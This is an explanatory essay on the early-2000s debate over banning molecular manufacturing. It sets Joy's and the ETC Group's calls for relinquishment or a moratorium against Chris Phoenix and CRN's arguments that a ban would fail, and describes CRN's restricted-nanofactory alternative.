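# Chris Phoenix and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology on banning molecular manufacturing

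## What molecular manufacturing is, and who wanted it stopped

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed technology in which computer-controlled machines would build products molecule by molecule, with every atom in a planned place. It is also called molecular nanotechnology or atomically precise manufacturing. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy investigated it as a possible source of catastrophe and found little consensus on whether it is feasible, how anyone would develop it, or when.

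In the early 2000s, the mere prospect of molecular manufacturing led some people to demand that work on it stop. The computer scientist Bill Joy wanted humanity to give up the technology, and the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a halt that would include laboratory work.

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder took the dangers just as seriously but thought a ban was the wrong remedy. In December 2002 they founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a non-profit based in New York. Treder, who had managed technology and communications companies, ran it, and Phoenix directed its research. In its first press release, CRN (2003) said it hoped for a world in which people use nanotechnology widely for good purposes while "effective administration" limits the malicious uses.

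### Nanofactories, grey goo and sunscreen

The dispute centres on the nanofactory, a self-contained machine perhaps the size of a microwave oven. It would take in chemical feedstock and a digital design and produce a finished product, possibly another nanofactory.

Molecular manufacturing would be far too slow unless vast numbers of mechanical arms worked at once. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, according to ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003). A single arm placing a million atoms every second would need about 1.6 billion years to work through that gram. Proponents expected to get enough arms by having tiny machines build more machines. CRN's founders told WorldChanging, in *Revolution in a Box*, that intricate laboratory techniques would produce the first, very small nanofactory, which would then build bigger ones.

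In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix said that if a factory can copy itself in a day, a month is enough to make about a billion factories. The number doubles every day, so one factory becomes 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, after thirty days. On day twenty there are only about a million, a tenth of one per cent of the final number, so a government that waited for the factories to become common would have little time left to act. The billion figure is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because it holds only if somebody keeps every factory supplied with feedstock.

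Grey goo is the more exotic idea of free-roaming machines that gather their own raw material and turn living matter into copies of themselves. Drexler illustrated the danger with a replicator that copies itself in a thousand seconds. In ten hours, 36 doublings would turn one replicator into more than 68 billion. In less than two days, the replicators would outweigh the Earth, again assuming that nothing runs short.

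A benchtop nanofactory is far from being grey goo. Phoenix told GiveWell that a designer of grey goo would have to shrink the factory and its feedstock processor, make them mobile, give each machine a small computer and a system for harvesting materials, and keep the whole thing too small to clean up easily. This work would serve no practical purpose. Phoenix thought someone would probably try it eventually, but he worried more about new weapons that nanofactories could make at the doubling rate.

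The nanotechnology already on sale in the early 2000s was different from molecular manufacturing. It consisted mostly of nanomaterials, which are particles and materials engineered at the scale of a nanometre, a billionth of a metre. Zinc oxide, for example, is a white paste in ordinary sunscreen but transparent as nanoparticles. Such particles may or may not be toxic, but they do not build anything or copy themselves. *The future of nanotechnology*, in Physics World, called this kind "evolutionary" and Drexler's kind "radical". In public argument people often used "nanotechnology" for both, so a call to halt it could refer to products such as face cream or to self-copying factories.

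### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and he was not hostile to technology. He had enjoyed Drexler's book in the 1980s, but put the subject aside because physicists persuaded him that the idea might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy (2000) wrote in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, that the breakthrough to Drexler's molecular "assemblers" was quite likely within twenty years. It did not come in that time, but much of his argument does not depend on the date.

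He treated genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because all three could produce things that replicate. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, but one robot can become many. He knew runaway copying from his work on computer networks, where at worst it disables a machine or a network. Uncontrolled copying of physical devices would do physical damage, and the results he listed included grey goo, which a simple laboratory accident might cause.

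Joy's other main worry was who could cause such damage. Nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activities. He thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, which individuals or small groups could have. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments had largely developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit and had a strong incentive to hurry.

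With molecular manufacturing, knowledge alone makes an individual dangerous only once the tools are common. Until someone builds the first nanofactory, a lone terrorist faces the same unsolved engineering problem as everyone else. Joy therefore feared a world in which the technology had matured and spread, and he wanted to stop development before that happened.

The history of the atomic bomb suggested to Joy that stopping gets harder with time. The physicists at Los Alamos began work because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, but they continued after Germany's defeat, in Joy's view because the project had gathered momentum. After the war, the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed that states hand nuclear weapons work over to an international agency. The United States took a version of that plan to the United Nations in 1946, but it was never adopted. The Soviet Union exploded its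 first bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both powers had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy feared a similar race over the new technologies and thought it would be very hard to end once it began.

Joy considered other solutions. Drexler had proposed an active shield, a sort of immune system for the biosphere that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that nothing could prevent such a shield from attacking the biosphere itself. Escape into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. That left relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

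This goes well beyond a ban on weapons, because it also covers the research that leads to them. But Joy never listed what should be given up. He did not want to abandon all of genetics, and thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care. For the rest, he described a process that is hard to turn into law, in which humanity would first agree on what it wanted and where it was going, and then work out what to relinquish.

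Joy's precedent was biological weapons. The United States had unilaterally given up developing them, reasoning that they would take enormous effort to create and that rogue states or terrorists could then easily copy them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 followed. Joy wanted a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, covering cyberspace as well as physical facilities. Companies would need new protections for their intellectual property before they would accept that much openness, and scientists would need an ethical code and the courage to blow the whistle on colleagues.

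Joy acknowledged that verification would be difficult. Nuclear tests and radioactivity are easy to detect, and nuclear technology, unlike the new technologies, divides reasonably well into civilian and military parts. He wrote that verification gets harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work. By that standard, molecular manufacturing is close to the worst case, since the same nanofactory could make medical equipment or weapons. The biological weapons treaty was also a poor model for verification because it has no inspectorate.

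### A treaty for "inner space"

Sean Howard, who edited the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, proposed such an agreement in *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction*, a 2002 paper that the Pari Center has republished. His treaty would cover "inner space", by which he meant the world of atoms and molecules.

Howard worried about military interest in nanotechnology. The US Department of Defense was receiving $180 million of the government's nanotechnology money for 2002, and the Army had just given the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $50 million to develop advanced uniforms and armour for soldiers. A rival state would find it hard to tell such defensive work from the beginnings of a weapons programme, and might start its own. Howard was less inclined than Joy to imagine terrorists inventing anything. He thought they could only steal or divert from a highly developed base of knowledge and equipment,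 and that governments and companies were building that base.

He sketched two treaties. The first, Version A, adapts the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 almost clause by clause. States could explore and engineer the nanoscale freely for peaceful purposes, but could not develop, test or deploy nanotechnological weapons. Each government would be responsible for its private companies as well as its own agencies, and would open its facilities to inspectors from other member states after reasonable notice.

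Version B would prohibit nanotechnology altogether. A new Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would run a global verification system and could refer violators to the UN Security Council. Member states could request challenge inspections of suspect sites. Howard did not think negotiators could blend the two versions. People who worry about what others might do with the technology will want the first version, while those who think the technology itself is the danger will want Version B.

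Both drafts have problems with scope. Version B covers any nanotechnological engineering of atomic and molecular space, which includes sunscreen as well as nanofactories, and it has no clear boundary with ordinary chemistry. Version A depends on a line between offensive and defensive research, and Howard himself asked who would draw it and how inspectors could do their job without exposing trade secrets. He offered the texts only to stimulate debate and saw no realistic chance of early negotiations. But he also thought that delay would make the technology harder to control, and that by the time the danger was clear it might be too late.

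### The ETC Group's demands

The ETC Group (Action Group on Erosion, Technology and Concentration) came to the subject through consumer products. Under its earlier name, RAFI, it had campaigned against genetically modified crops. It first called for a moratorium in *No Small Matter!* (2002), a communiqué dated May/June but released in July (Zehle 2002). The group wanted heads of state at that August's Johannesburg summit on sustainable development to declare an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials and to begin a worldwide evaluation of their effects.

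The evidence came largely from researchers at Rice University in Texas. In March they had told the US Environmental Protection Agency that nanoparticles accumulate in the livers of laboratory animals and that living cells take them up. One of the researchers, Mark Wiesner, wondered whether carbon nanotubes, which are long and needle-like, might be "the next asbestos". He also said that nanotubes posed little threat for the time being because they tend to clump together, though other researchers were working on ways to separate them. Production was growing, and one company near Chicago had shipped more than 250 tons of zinc oxide nanoparticles the previous year. American regulators had treated nanoscale titanium dioxide in sunscreen as a grade of an ingredient they had already approved.

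This first demand did not concern molecular manufacturing. The ETC Group pointed out that no self-replicating machine of any size existed, and saw no point in debating a possible apocalypse while nobody was studying the particles already being sold. Drexler's supporters were still unimpressed. The Foresight Institute, in *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials*, filed the news under a "ban-it-first-ask-questions-later" department.

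*The Big Down*, an 80-page report that the group launched at the World Social Forum in Brazil in January 2003, added the second demand. Its policy recommendations treat the two technologies separately:

- **Nanomaterials:** governments should declare an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new ones. Laboratory research could go on.
- **Molecular manufacturing:** it "must not proceed—even in the laboratory" without broad societal understanding and assessment.

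So the stricter rule applied to molecular manufacturing, which did not yet exist. Neither demand was for a permanent ban, but the condition attached to molecular manufacturing was vague, because the ETC Group did not say how to tell when society had understood enough. The group proposed debating the question under an International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies (ICENT), and it also proposed a new UN centre to monitor corporate power over technologies and markets.

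Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported that Pat Mooney, the group's executive director, ranked ICENT above either moratorium and said the halt could be short-lived if scientists agreed on safety protocols and government oversight.

This may not have settled the group's objections, because many of them had nothing to do with safety. The ETC Group expected companies to gain monopoly control over processes that underlie all matter, living and non-living. It saw the history of technology since the Renaissance as a series of industrial revolutions that enriched innovators and, in their early generations, made the poor poorer. It noted that British working-class wages tended downward between 1760 and 1845. It therefore wanted people to ask first who owns any new technology, who controls it, and whom it was designed to benefit. Those questions would still apply to a nanofactory that passed every safety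 test. The group gave less weight to grey goo. It described that danger too, but suspected that "green goo", living organisms altered to do industrial work, might prove the greater risk.

Critics attacked both demands. Mihail Roco, who oversaw the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, told Semiconductor Digest that most of the report's material was real but that its conclusions were disconnected from it. The law professor Glenn Harlan Reynolds thought regulators should judge nanomaterials by their characteristics rather than by how they are made. He considered a moratorium on molecular manufacturing no more useful than one on faster-than-light travel, since "No one is doing it anyway." That is a fair point about urgency but a weaker argument against acting early, because a halt costs least before anyone has built a business on the technology, and Howard had already warned against waiting.

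In April 2003, ETC Group's *Size Matters!* extended the group's proposed moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles from commercial production to laboratory use, and called for it to be mandatory. It cited two recent studies in which nanotubes appeared to damage the lungs of mice, although it also called the available research on nanotube toxicity inadequate and inconclusive. The group considered that uncertainty a reason to stop, because consumers were already being exposed. It made its case again in June 2004 in *The Little Big Down*, a short introduction to nanotechnology for civil society. By then it wanted to restrict laboratory work on both nanoparticles and molecular manufacturing, which made it even easier to confuse a dispute about the toxicity of particles with one about factories that could copy themselves.

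## Why Phoenix thought a ban would fail and do harm

Phoenix thought a ban on molecular manufacturing would not hold, and that trying to impose one would make the world more dangerous. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a law that some people break can still do good.

Phoenix opposed a ban even though he thought the technology was dangerous. In *Can we have "some" regulation of nanotech?*, an essay for the Foresight Institute's discussion site Nanodot, he predicted that unregulated molecular manufacturing could easily set off an arms race, destroy the basis of international trade, and make weapons and surveillance devices available to individuals. He also predicted that computer crime would become physical, writing, "If your web site is hacked, you're dead." The essay is undated but probably dates from around 2001.

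Phoenix thought total control would be just as bad. Preventing independent development everywhere would probably require destroying the world's technology base by force or watching everyone all the time. A central source would then distribute technology, and everyone would live under a dictatorship. He wanted a middle path that would restrain ordinary criminals, terrorists and destructive teenagers without creating a black market or a revolt.

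### The precedents

Phoenix thought that attempts to regulate technology had usually failed in the long term. He noted that China could not keep out opium and that Japan modernized after Commodore Perry's American warships arrived in 1853. He thought the US war on drugs had probably enlarged the market and certainly strengthened criminals. He also cited India and Pakistan, which had recently tested nuclear weapons.

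These cases differ a good deal. In China and Japan, a foreign power with better weapons overrode one country's policy. That is a reason for a country not to give up a technology alone, but it is weak evidence about a worldwide agreement. Illegal drugs are cheap, easy to hide and in demand everywhere, so they resemble nanofactories that already exist much more than the difficult research needed to build one. The nuclear example is closest to a worldwide ban, because an international treaty prohibited the spread of the bomb, although India and Pakistan had never joined it.

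The Japanese example can also support the other side. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), lists the Tokugawa shogunate's 250-year ban on firearms among historical cases of technological restraint. Both readings are fair, since Japan's policy lasted a long time but collapsed when outsiders arrived with better guns.

Phoenix's choice between a wrecked technology base and total surveillance also leaves out milder possibilities. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points to nuclear power in the United States, where nobody both started and finished a new plant between 1978 and 2023, while the rest of the economy continued to develop. Heavy regulation can evidently stop one industry in one country. But reactors are very large, and other countries kept building them. Phoenix was describing what it would take to stop every project in the world, which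 makes his estimate less extreme than it sounds.

### Whether a ban could hold

In *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, Phoenix (2002) gave two reasons for calling relinquishment flawed. First, he thought it would almost certainly be impossible to prevent development everywhere in the world. China, Europe and Japan had thriving nanotechnology programmes, and biotechnology, microscopic machines and scanning-probe microscopes (instruments that can image and move single atoms) were making the work easier every year. Second, he thought the benefits were too good to pass up, including clean and cheap manufacturing, environmental repair, medical breakthroughs and easier access to space. If he was right about these benefits, a ban would sacrifice them, and people would have a reason to break it.

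Phoenix also argued that a ban would make enforcement harder. Drawing on the writer Jane Jacobs, he held that organisations which guard against threats by force need discipline, loyalty and respect for tradition, and that these habits make them bad at innovation. Police dealing with molecular manufacturing would therefore depend on other people to invent the new tools they needed, and outlawing the research would prevent this. The objection only works if some people evade the ban, because otherwise the police would not need the tools.

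The foreign programmes are weaker evidence than they look, because nanotechnology programmes at the time covered materials, electronics and much else, and few researchers were trying to build a nanofactory. The physicist Mark Gubrud, whose work on arms races Phoenix cited, had written in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that no country led the race to build Drexler's assemblers "because there isn't any race and no one is even close". Phoenix's argument about the enabling technologies was stronger, since they would keep improving whether or not anyone wanted a nanofactory. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same point in *Promise and Peril* (2000), his reply to Joy. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of a trend towards miniaturization throughout technology, with no central effort that anyone could shut down.

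Reynolds, the law professor who had dismissed the ETC Group's moratorium, worked out the practical difficulties in more detail than Phoenix did. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, described four:

- **Definition:** a ban on building assemblers alone would leave legal a great deal of research that leads straight to them. A broader one would catch chip-making and much of biotechnology.
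- **Concealment:** researchers used computers and scanning microscopes, which were inexpensive and often homemade. Inspectors would find no enrichment plants or unusual chemicals to give an illegal laboratory away.
- **Bureaucracy:** scientists would need permission for any work near the boundary, which would slow legitimate research without catching the hidden kind.
- **Perfection:** a ban that stopped 99.999% of the research but missed a few projects run by rogue states would, he thought, do about as much harm as no ban, and would hand those states a monopoly.

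Whether a ban could work depends largely on how large a project it would take to build the first nanofactory. If a few people with homemade microscopes could do it, Reynolds is right and no inspectorate could cope. Gubrud expected it to take a multi-billion-dollar effort that a small team could not manage in the near term, though he also expected the cost to fall steeply as general technology improved. On that view, only a few governments could break an early ban, and other governments would have some chance of noticing. Later, a ban would have to cover many more people. Phoenix's claim that a ban would fail is therefore much stronger for a permanent ban than for one lasting ten or twenty years.

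In *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology*, CRN's Treder (2003) denied only that anyone could enforce a "permanent, global prohibition" on molecular manufacturing. He accepted that it might be possible to delay the technology, and called nuclear non-proliferation "more or less successful", although many nations had still acquired the bomb.

The nuclear record is better than Phoenix's example of India and Pakistan suggests. After India's first test in 1974, the CIA judged that ten other nations had the potential and the incentives to build nuclear weapons. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa did so, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. He thinks people underestimate restraint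 because weapons that nobody built are mostly forgotten.

Other weapons bans have a mixed record. *AI and Arms Control*, a study of past attempts, finds that the ban on permanently blinding lasers has worked remarkably well so far, while limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities did not last in wartime. It also notes that states have shown restraint for different reasons, from fear of instability to revulsion at particular injuries.

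It is unclear how much of this applies to molecular manufacturing. Nuclear inspectors can track fissile material, but a nanofactory would need no comparable material. Maas suggests that restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain development path, no profitable uses along the way, and a single institution in charge. Molecular manufacturing fits the first condition well but the other two badly, at least if Phoenix was right that many industries would develop the necessary techniques for their own reasons.

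The most recent evidence on verification is discouraging. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control treaties concluded between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. States can comply with a treaty that nobody inspects, so these figures don't measure compliance. But a ban on molecular manufacturing would need unusually good inspection, because forbidden work would look so much like ordinary chemistry.

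Wan and colleagues are more hopeful about treaties that willing states make without waiting for the rest. The Convention on Cluster Munitions attracted 111 signatories that way, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Such a treaty can slowly make a weapon disreputable. A similar treaty on molecular manufacturing would bind the countries least able to build a nanofactory, but not the ones Phoenix worried about.

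Overall, the record supports Phoenix's doubts about a permanent worldwide ban, but not his broader claim that attempts to regulate technology have usually failed.

### Whether trying would make things worse

CRN explained the harm a ban would do using the precautionary principle, the idea that lack of scientific certainty should not stop people from guarding against serious damage. Treder distinguished two forms of the principle. The strict form requires inaction whenever action might pose a risk. The active form requires people to look for less risky alternatives, use them where they exist, and take responsibility for the remaining risks. He rejected the strict form because it would forbid nearly all research and ignores the risks of doing nothing.

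Phoenix named three risks of banning molecular manufacturing. The world might find no other solution to some pressing problems, less responsible people might develop the technology while responsible people held back, and nobody would understand it well enough to deal with its misuse. The first would arise even if everyone obeyed the ban, but the other two depend on somebody breaking it.

The active form would still recommend a ban if one were feasible and safer than the alternatives, because Treder said that the right course was the least risky plan that is "realistically feasible". The principle therefore gives CRN no independent argument against relinquishment, and the dispute depends on what an imperfectly enforced ban would do.

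Robert Freitas, a researcher at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in California, gave the clearest account of why a ban that some people evade would do harm. In *Molecular Manufacturing*, Freitas (2006) argued that attempts to block research would fail and would mostly slow down the responsible groups who might develop defences. He had concluded in 2000 that defences against self-copying machines were feasible but would take significant effort. A ban would therefore leave the world without these defences against an attacker who ignored it.

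Cheating would make a ban worse than no ban only if a small lead mattered a great deal. Phoenix recognized this, and one of the assumptions in his Nanodot essay was that a one-year lead after the first assembler would be enough to make the laggards "mostly harmless", though he added that he was not sure of it. Gubrud thought a decisive lead unlikely, because rivals would be hurrying to catch up and their nuclear weapons would deter an attack until molecular manufacturing had become very refined. If he was right, a country that cheated would gain an advantage but probably not the power to dominate everyone who had kept the agreement.

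Gubrud also argued in the Nanodot discussion of Phoenix's essay that even imperfect regulation can avert an arms race. According to the overview in Foresight Institute's *Nanotech regulation*, he wanted to separate "symmetric" threats from "asymmetric" ones, and Phoenix agreed that it was important to distinguish military threats from rogue ones. This distinction weakens Reynolds's demand for perfection. Two large states that limit their arsenals can avoid a race even if neither finds every hidden workshop, because a workshop does not threaten the balance between them, though it may still threaten a city. But Gubrud was defending arms control, not the relinquishment of research, and he warned in his 1997 paper that such agreements would need unprecedented cooperation and could collapse if states kept threatening each other.

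Freitas quotes with approval Reynolds's example of a ban that backfired. Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and Reynolds wrote that, as a result, German missiles bombarded London "rather than the other way around". The example is not very persuasive. The missiles came nearly seventy years after the law, which applied to private experimenters in one country, and they came from a large state programme that Britain could have matched if its government had wanted to. At most, the example is another warning against one country holding back alone.

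Phoenix's own argument about harm was that a ban would create a black market. Once somebody could build a nanofactory, he wrote, people would demand access to it, and if they could not get a legal one they would get an illegal one. Smuggling would be impossible to prevent because the factories could copy themselves, and illegal factories would presumably have no controls on what they made. This is a strong argument against banning nanofactories after they exist, but it has less force against Joy, who wanted to stop the research before there was anything to smuggle. To answer Joy, Phoenix also had to show that hidden research would succeed, which depends on his weaker argument that a ban could not hold.

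### Joy's replies

Phoenix did not name Joy in the Nanodot essay or in *Ethical Administration*, although the later essay puts Joy's word "relinquishment" in quotation marks. CRN's early papers and releases on the subject do not name Joy either, and his exchanges were with other people.

Late in 2000, Freitas reports, Joy answered him on defences, complaining that a shield against grey goo appeared "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it. If Joy is right, the argument that a ban would leave the world without defences is much weaker, at least for defences that themselves roam the environment. His objection does not apply to simpler measures such as monitoring, or research into how an attack might work.

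In December 2003 Joy told *Wired* that "these technologies won't stop themselves" and concluded that people should do all they could to give "the good guys a head start". Freitas, one of his critics, presented this as an admission that responsible groups should develop defences quickly. *Bill Joy today*, a Foresight Institute note on Nanodot, called Joy's remark the bottom line of the interview and added that it "sounds right to me". The note is signed "CP", which probably stands for Christine Peterson, who also wrote for the site, rather than Chris Phoenix.

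In the full interview, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss 2003), Joy stopped well short of agreeing with Freitas. He made the remark about a head start while discussing terrorism and epidemics, and did not explain what a head start would involve. He also said "I stand by everything I wrote." He wanted scientists to police themselves, perhaps under something like a Hippocratic oath, and did not want governments to impose control through centralized surveillance. But he had written two book manuscripts on the subject and was holding back the one that offered remedies because his own prescriptions did not satisfy him, which suggests that he had not found a workable way to relinquish anything.

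Peterson's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower risk* quotes a later talk in which Joy spoke of better policy, including the use of markets, to steer the world to "a lower-risk place". By then he was emphasizing incentives.

### CRN's answer to the ETC Group

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) replied publicly to the ETC Group on 1 February 2003 in *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN*. Despite the title, Treder agreed with many of the group's points, especially that the benefits of advanced nanotechnology should reach every level of world society. He thought more research was the quickest way to achieve this. CRN also objected that the ETC Group had not separated biotechnology, nanomaterials and molecular manufacturing clearly enough, when each needed its own analysis and rules.

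CRN then blurred the same distinction. It correctly reported that the ETC Group wanted a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, but argued against a halt to "all research and development into nanotechnology", which the group had not demanded. CRN's warning that a global shutdown would drive research underground and create an unstable black market was about molecular manufacturing. The warning is relevant to the ETC Group's other demand, which was to halt work on molecular manufacturing, even in the laboratory, until society had understood and assessed the technology. But CRN did not mention this demand. A conditional halt is closer to the delay that Treder had called possible a month earlier than to the permanent prohibition he had rejected.

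Two weeks later, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Patchwork regulation of nanotech could be grave danger, warns CRN* (2003) also criticized uncoordinated rules, arguing that they might be worse than the risks they addressed. It was responding to a report from the University of Toronto's Joint Centre for Bioethics that had warned of a growing backlash against nanotechnology. CRN called complete relinquishment and entirely unfettered development equally irresponsible. Phoenix said that in many areas a middle course was "demonstrably safer than either extreme", but the release does not demonstrate this.

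### The bans Phoenix accepted

In his Nanodot essay, Phoenix allowed that temporary regulation "might do more good than harm", since technology was changing so fast that any specific rule would be obsolete within a decade. In the discussion that followed, according to the Foresight Institute overview, he said that short-term regulation could "buy time" to prepare defences, education, surveillance and social systems. A moratorium has a similar purpose, but Phoenix wanted people to keep studying the technology during the delay.

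He also supported permanent bans on particular devices. In *Ethical Administration*, Phoenix wanted to prohibit certain weapons, drugs and dangerous nanoscale robots but otherwise keep nanofactories as flexible as possible. In a 2004 paper on safe manufacturing, whose abstract appears in Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, he and Drexler wrote that governments could and should prohibit people from building any dangerous grey-goo machine. Nanofactories would not need such machines, so the prohibition would cost industry almost nothing.

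Freitas had proposed a similar targeted ban in 2000, an immediate international moratorium on non-biological machines that forage for their own materials and copy themselves, with an exception for computer simulations. He later compared this to the law on fireworks and explosives, which lets anyone buy a highway flare, requires a licence for larger charges and reserves the most powerful explosives for the military.

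Kurzweil called his version "fine-grained" relinquishment. He endorsed a Foresight Institute guideline against machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, and he also endorsed banning machines that carry their own instructions for copying. Under the design he preferred, the broadcast architecture, each machine would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. He thought he and Joy agreed about the danger but differed over the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how broad a field people should give up.

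A targeted ban avoids several of the objections to a broad one, because few people have a commercial reason to break it and responsible researchers can go on developing defences. But it still has Reynolds's problem of definition, since the permitted research would teach people much of what they need for the forbidden machines. Reynolds nevertheless thought a moratorium on specific aspects of the work might eventually become appropriate, as one had in early biotechnology.

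A ban on self-copying machines would also fail to address the danger that worried Phoenix most, which was weapons. He and Drexler expected weapons to be easier to build than grey goo and more likely to attract investment. In a passage that Freitas quotes, they treated those weapons as a matter for arms control.

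## What CRN proposed instead of a ban

CRN took a position between relinquishment and what it called "resignation", giving up any attempt to manage the technology. In 2006 its founders told WorldChanging that people should develop molecular manufacturing as fast as they safely could. They also wanted to forestall an arms race, spread the benefits widely, and stop any one nation, bloc or company from monopolizing the technology. Their plan combined a nanofactory that builds only approved designs, a single programme to develop it, and an international administration to oversee its use.

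### A factory that builds only approved designs

Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, described the restricted nanofactory in detail. They preferred to control the factory separately from its products, and thought earlier discussion had treated regulation as a single scale from full relinquishment to no restriction. A nanofactory could build weapons or more nanofactories, but most of its products could not build anything. A car made in one could not turn into grey goo, any more than a steel car could. Governments could therefore control the factory very tightly and judge its products one at a time, as they already judge cars and nail guns.

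The machines that did the chemistry would be fixed inside the box and depend on its power supply, so they could not work on their own. They would make tiny blocks, which other machinery would join into larger blocks and eventually a full-size product. All instructions would pass through one interface, and the restrictions would go there.

The simplest version of the factory would hold a short list of safe designs, with no way to add more. Phoenix and Treder thought this fairly reliable but not very useful, and someone might still take the factory apart and reprogram it. They preferred a permanent connection to a central controller. The factory would need authorization for every job, report its condition, and disable itself permanently if anyone cut the connection. The controller would track each factory's location and could remotely shut down every factory of a given model if someone discovered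 a flaw.

Approved designs would come from a central library, which would attach a digital signature to each one. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but any factory can check it. If somebody changed a design, the signature would no longer match and the factory would not build it.

Phoenix and Treder still wanted ordinary people to invent things. Designers would work with blocks 1,000 atoms long on each side, or a billion atoms each. A diamond block of that size would be a little under 200 nanometres across, several times smaller than a bacterium. Each block could contain a motor or a computer, but not machinery for mechanochemistry, which means making chemical bonds by pushing molecules into position. They argued that without such machinery, a designer could not assemble the blocks into a new kind of nanofactory, so even children could safely design robots with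 them.

Suppose an engineer wants to make a motorized probe for clearing blocked arteries. Under the rules in the paper, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The engineer, who holds a certificate for designing more powerful products, assembles the probe from standard blocks in an approved design program.
2. The engineer has prototypes made for testing. Nobody else can make the probe yet.
3. Software checks how much energy and computing power the design contains and whether it is mechanically sound. Regulators then assess its safety and effectiveness, much as they do with medical devices now.
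4. The engineer sets a licence fee, and governments specify where people may make the probe. The library signs the design and adds a condition that only a doctor can order it.
5. A doctor orders a probe at a hospital. The nanofactory there checks the signature and the conditions, obtains authorization and builds it.

This works for a mechanical probe, but many useful medical tools would have to manipulate molecules. The standard blocks are too big to take part in biochemical reactions, which is one reason they are safe. A product that could do chemistry would need careful control even during design, because somebody might adapt it to build a nanofactory. Phoenix and Treder expected designers to need such new capabilities only rarely, but the need might be common in medicine, where CRN promised some of the greatest benefits.

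Phoenix and Treder also thought engineers could make the factory's controls "virtually unbreakable". The controls would have to be that strong, because anyone who got one factory to build an unapproved product could have it build an unrestricted nanofactory and distribute copies. They cite Drexler's estimate that a tabletop factory could duplicate itself in an hour. At that rate, with enough feedstock, one unrestricted factory could become about 16.8 million in a day. Remote shutdown would not stop the copies, because whoever made them would leave out the connection it requires.

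Signatures would keep outsiders from forging designs, but they would not stop an insider from misusing the secret key or a thief from altering the hardware that checks the signatures. Phoenix and Treder proposed to deal with tampering by having the factory report it immediately and the police arrest the culprit. That might deter a criminal but not a government that wanted to take a factory apart in its own laboratory.

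In *Nanofactories*, a later interview in the New Haven Independent, Phoenix said that the hazard would come more from how people used the products than from the nanofactory itself. In 2003 he and Treder had called products "far less dangerous" than factories. If his later view is right, safety depends more on the approval process, which they had conceded would rely partly on human institutions.

### One programme and cheap access

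In January 2003 Treder wrote that the safest option appeared to be "one and only one" development programme, followed by widespread but restricted use of the results. He promised that CRN would publicize any safer plan that seemed workable and would publicly retract its own if anyone found a fundamental flaw.

CRN wanted a single programme because, Phoenix and Treder argued, once somebody had developed molecular manufacturing, an independent project would be far easier and far more dangerous than the original. They proposed making the first nanofactory so widely available that few people would want another.

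Phoenix thought this would be cheap. In *Ethical Administration*, he imagined a two-pound tabletop factory that could process enough methanol to make a copy of itself in about an hour, for less than a dollar. Factories might then be cheap enough to give away. He also wanted people to be able to make some products without paying royalties or taxes, since any added cost would encourage illegal factories.

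Cheap access is a good answer to a black market in ordinary goods, but a government that wants weapons the library excludes still has its original motive to build an unrestricted factory. Treder himself wrote that no nation would risk letting another develop the technology first, because of its military potential. A single programme would also create the monopoly that CRN wanted to avoid, unless many nations shared control of it. CRN told WorldChanging that even a medium-sized nation would become a superpower if it alone had the technology. Rival governments would therefore have to trust the shared programme enough to give up their own.

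The plan needs much of the worldwide enforcement that Phoenix said a ban could not get. He and Treder expected that somebody would have to monitor and control research leading to molecular manufacturing. Inspectors would have as much trouble finding secret projects as under a ban. Fewer people would want to cheat under CRN's plan than under a ban, but those who did would probably find it easier, because nanofactories would have given everyone powerful computers and instruments.

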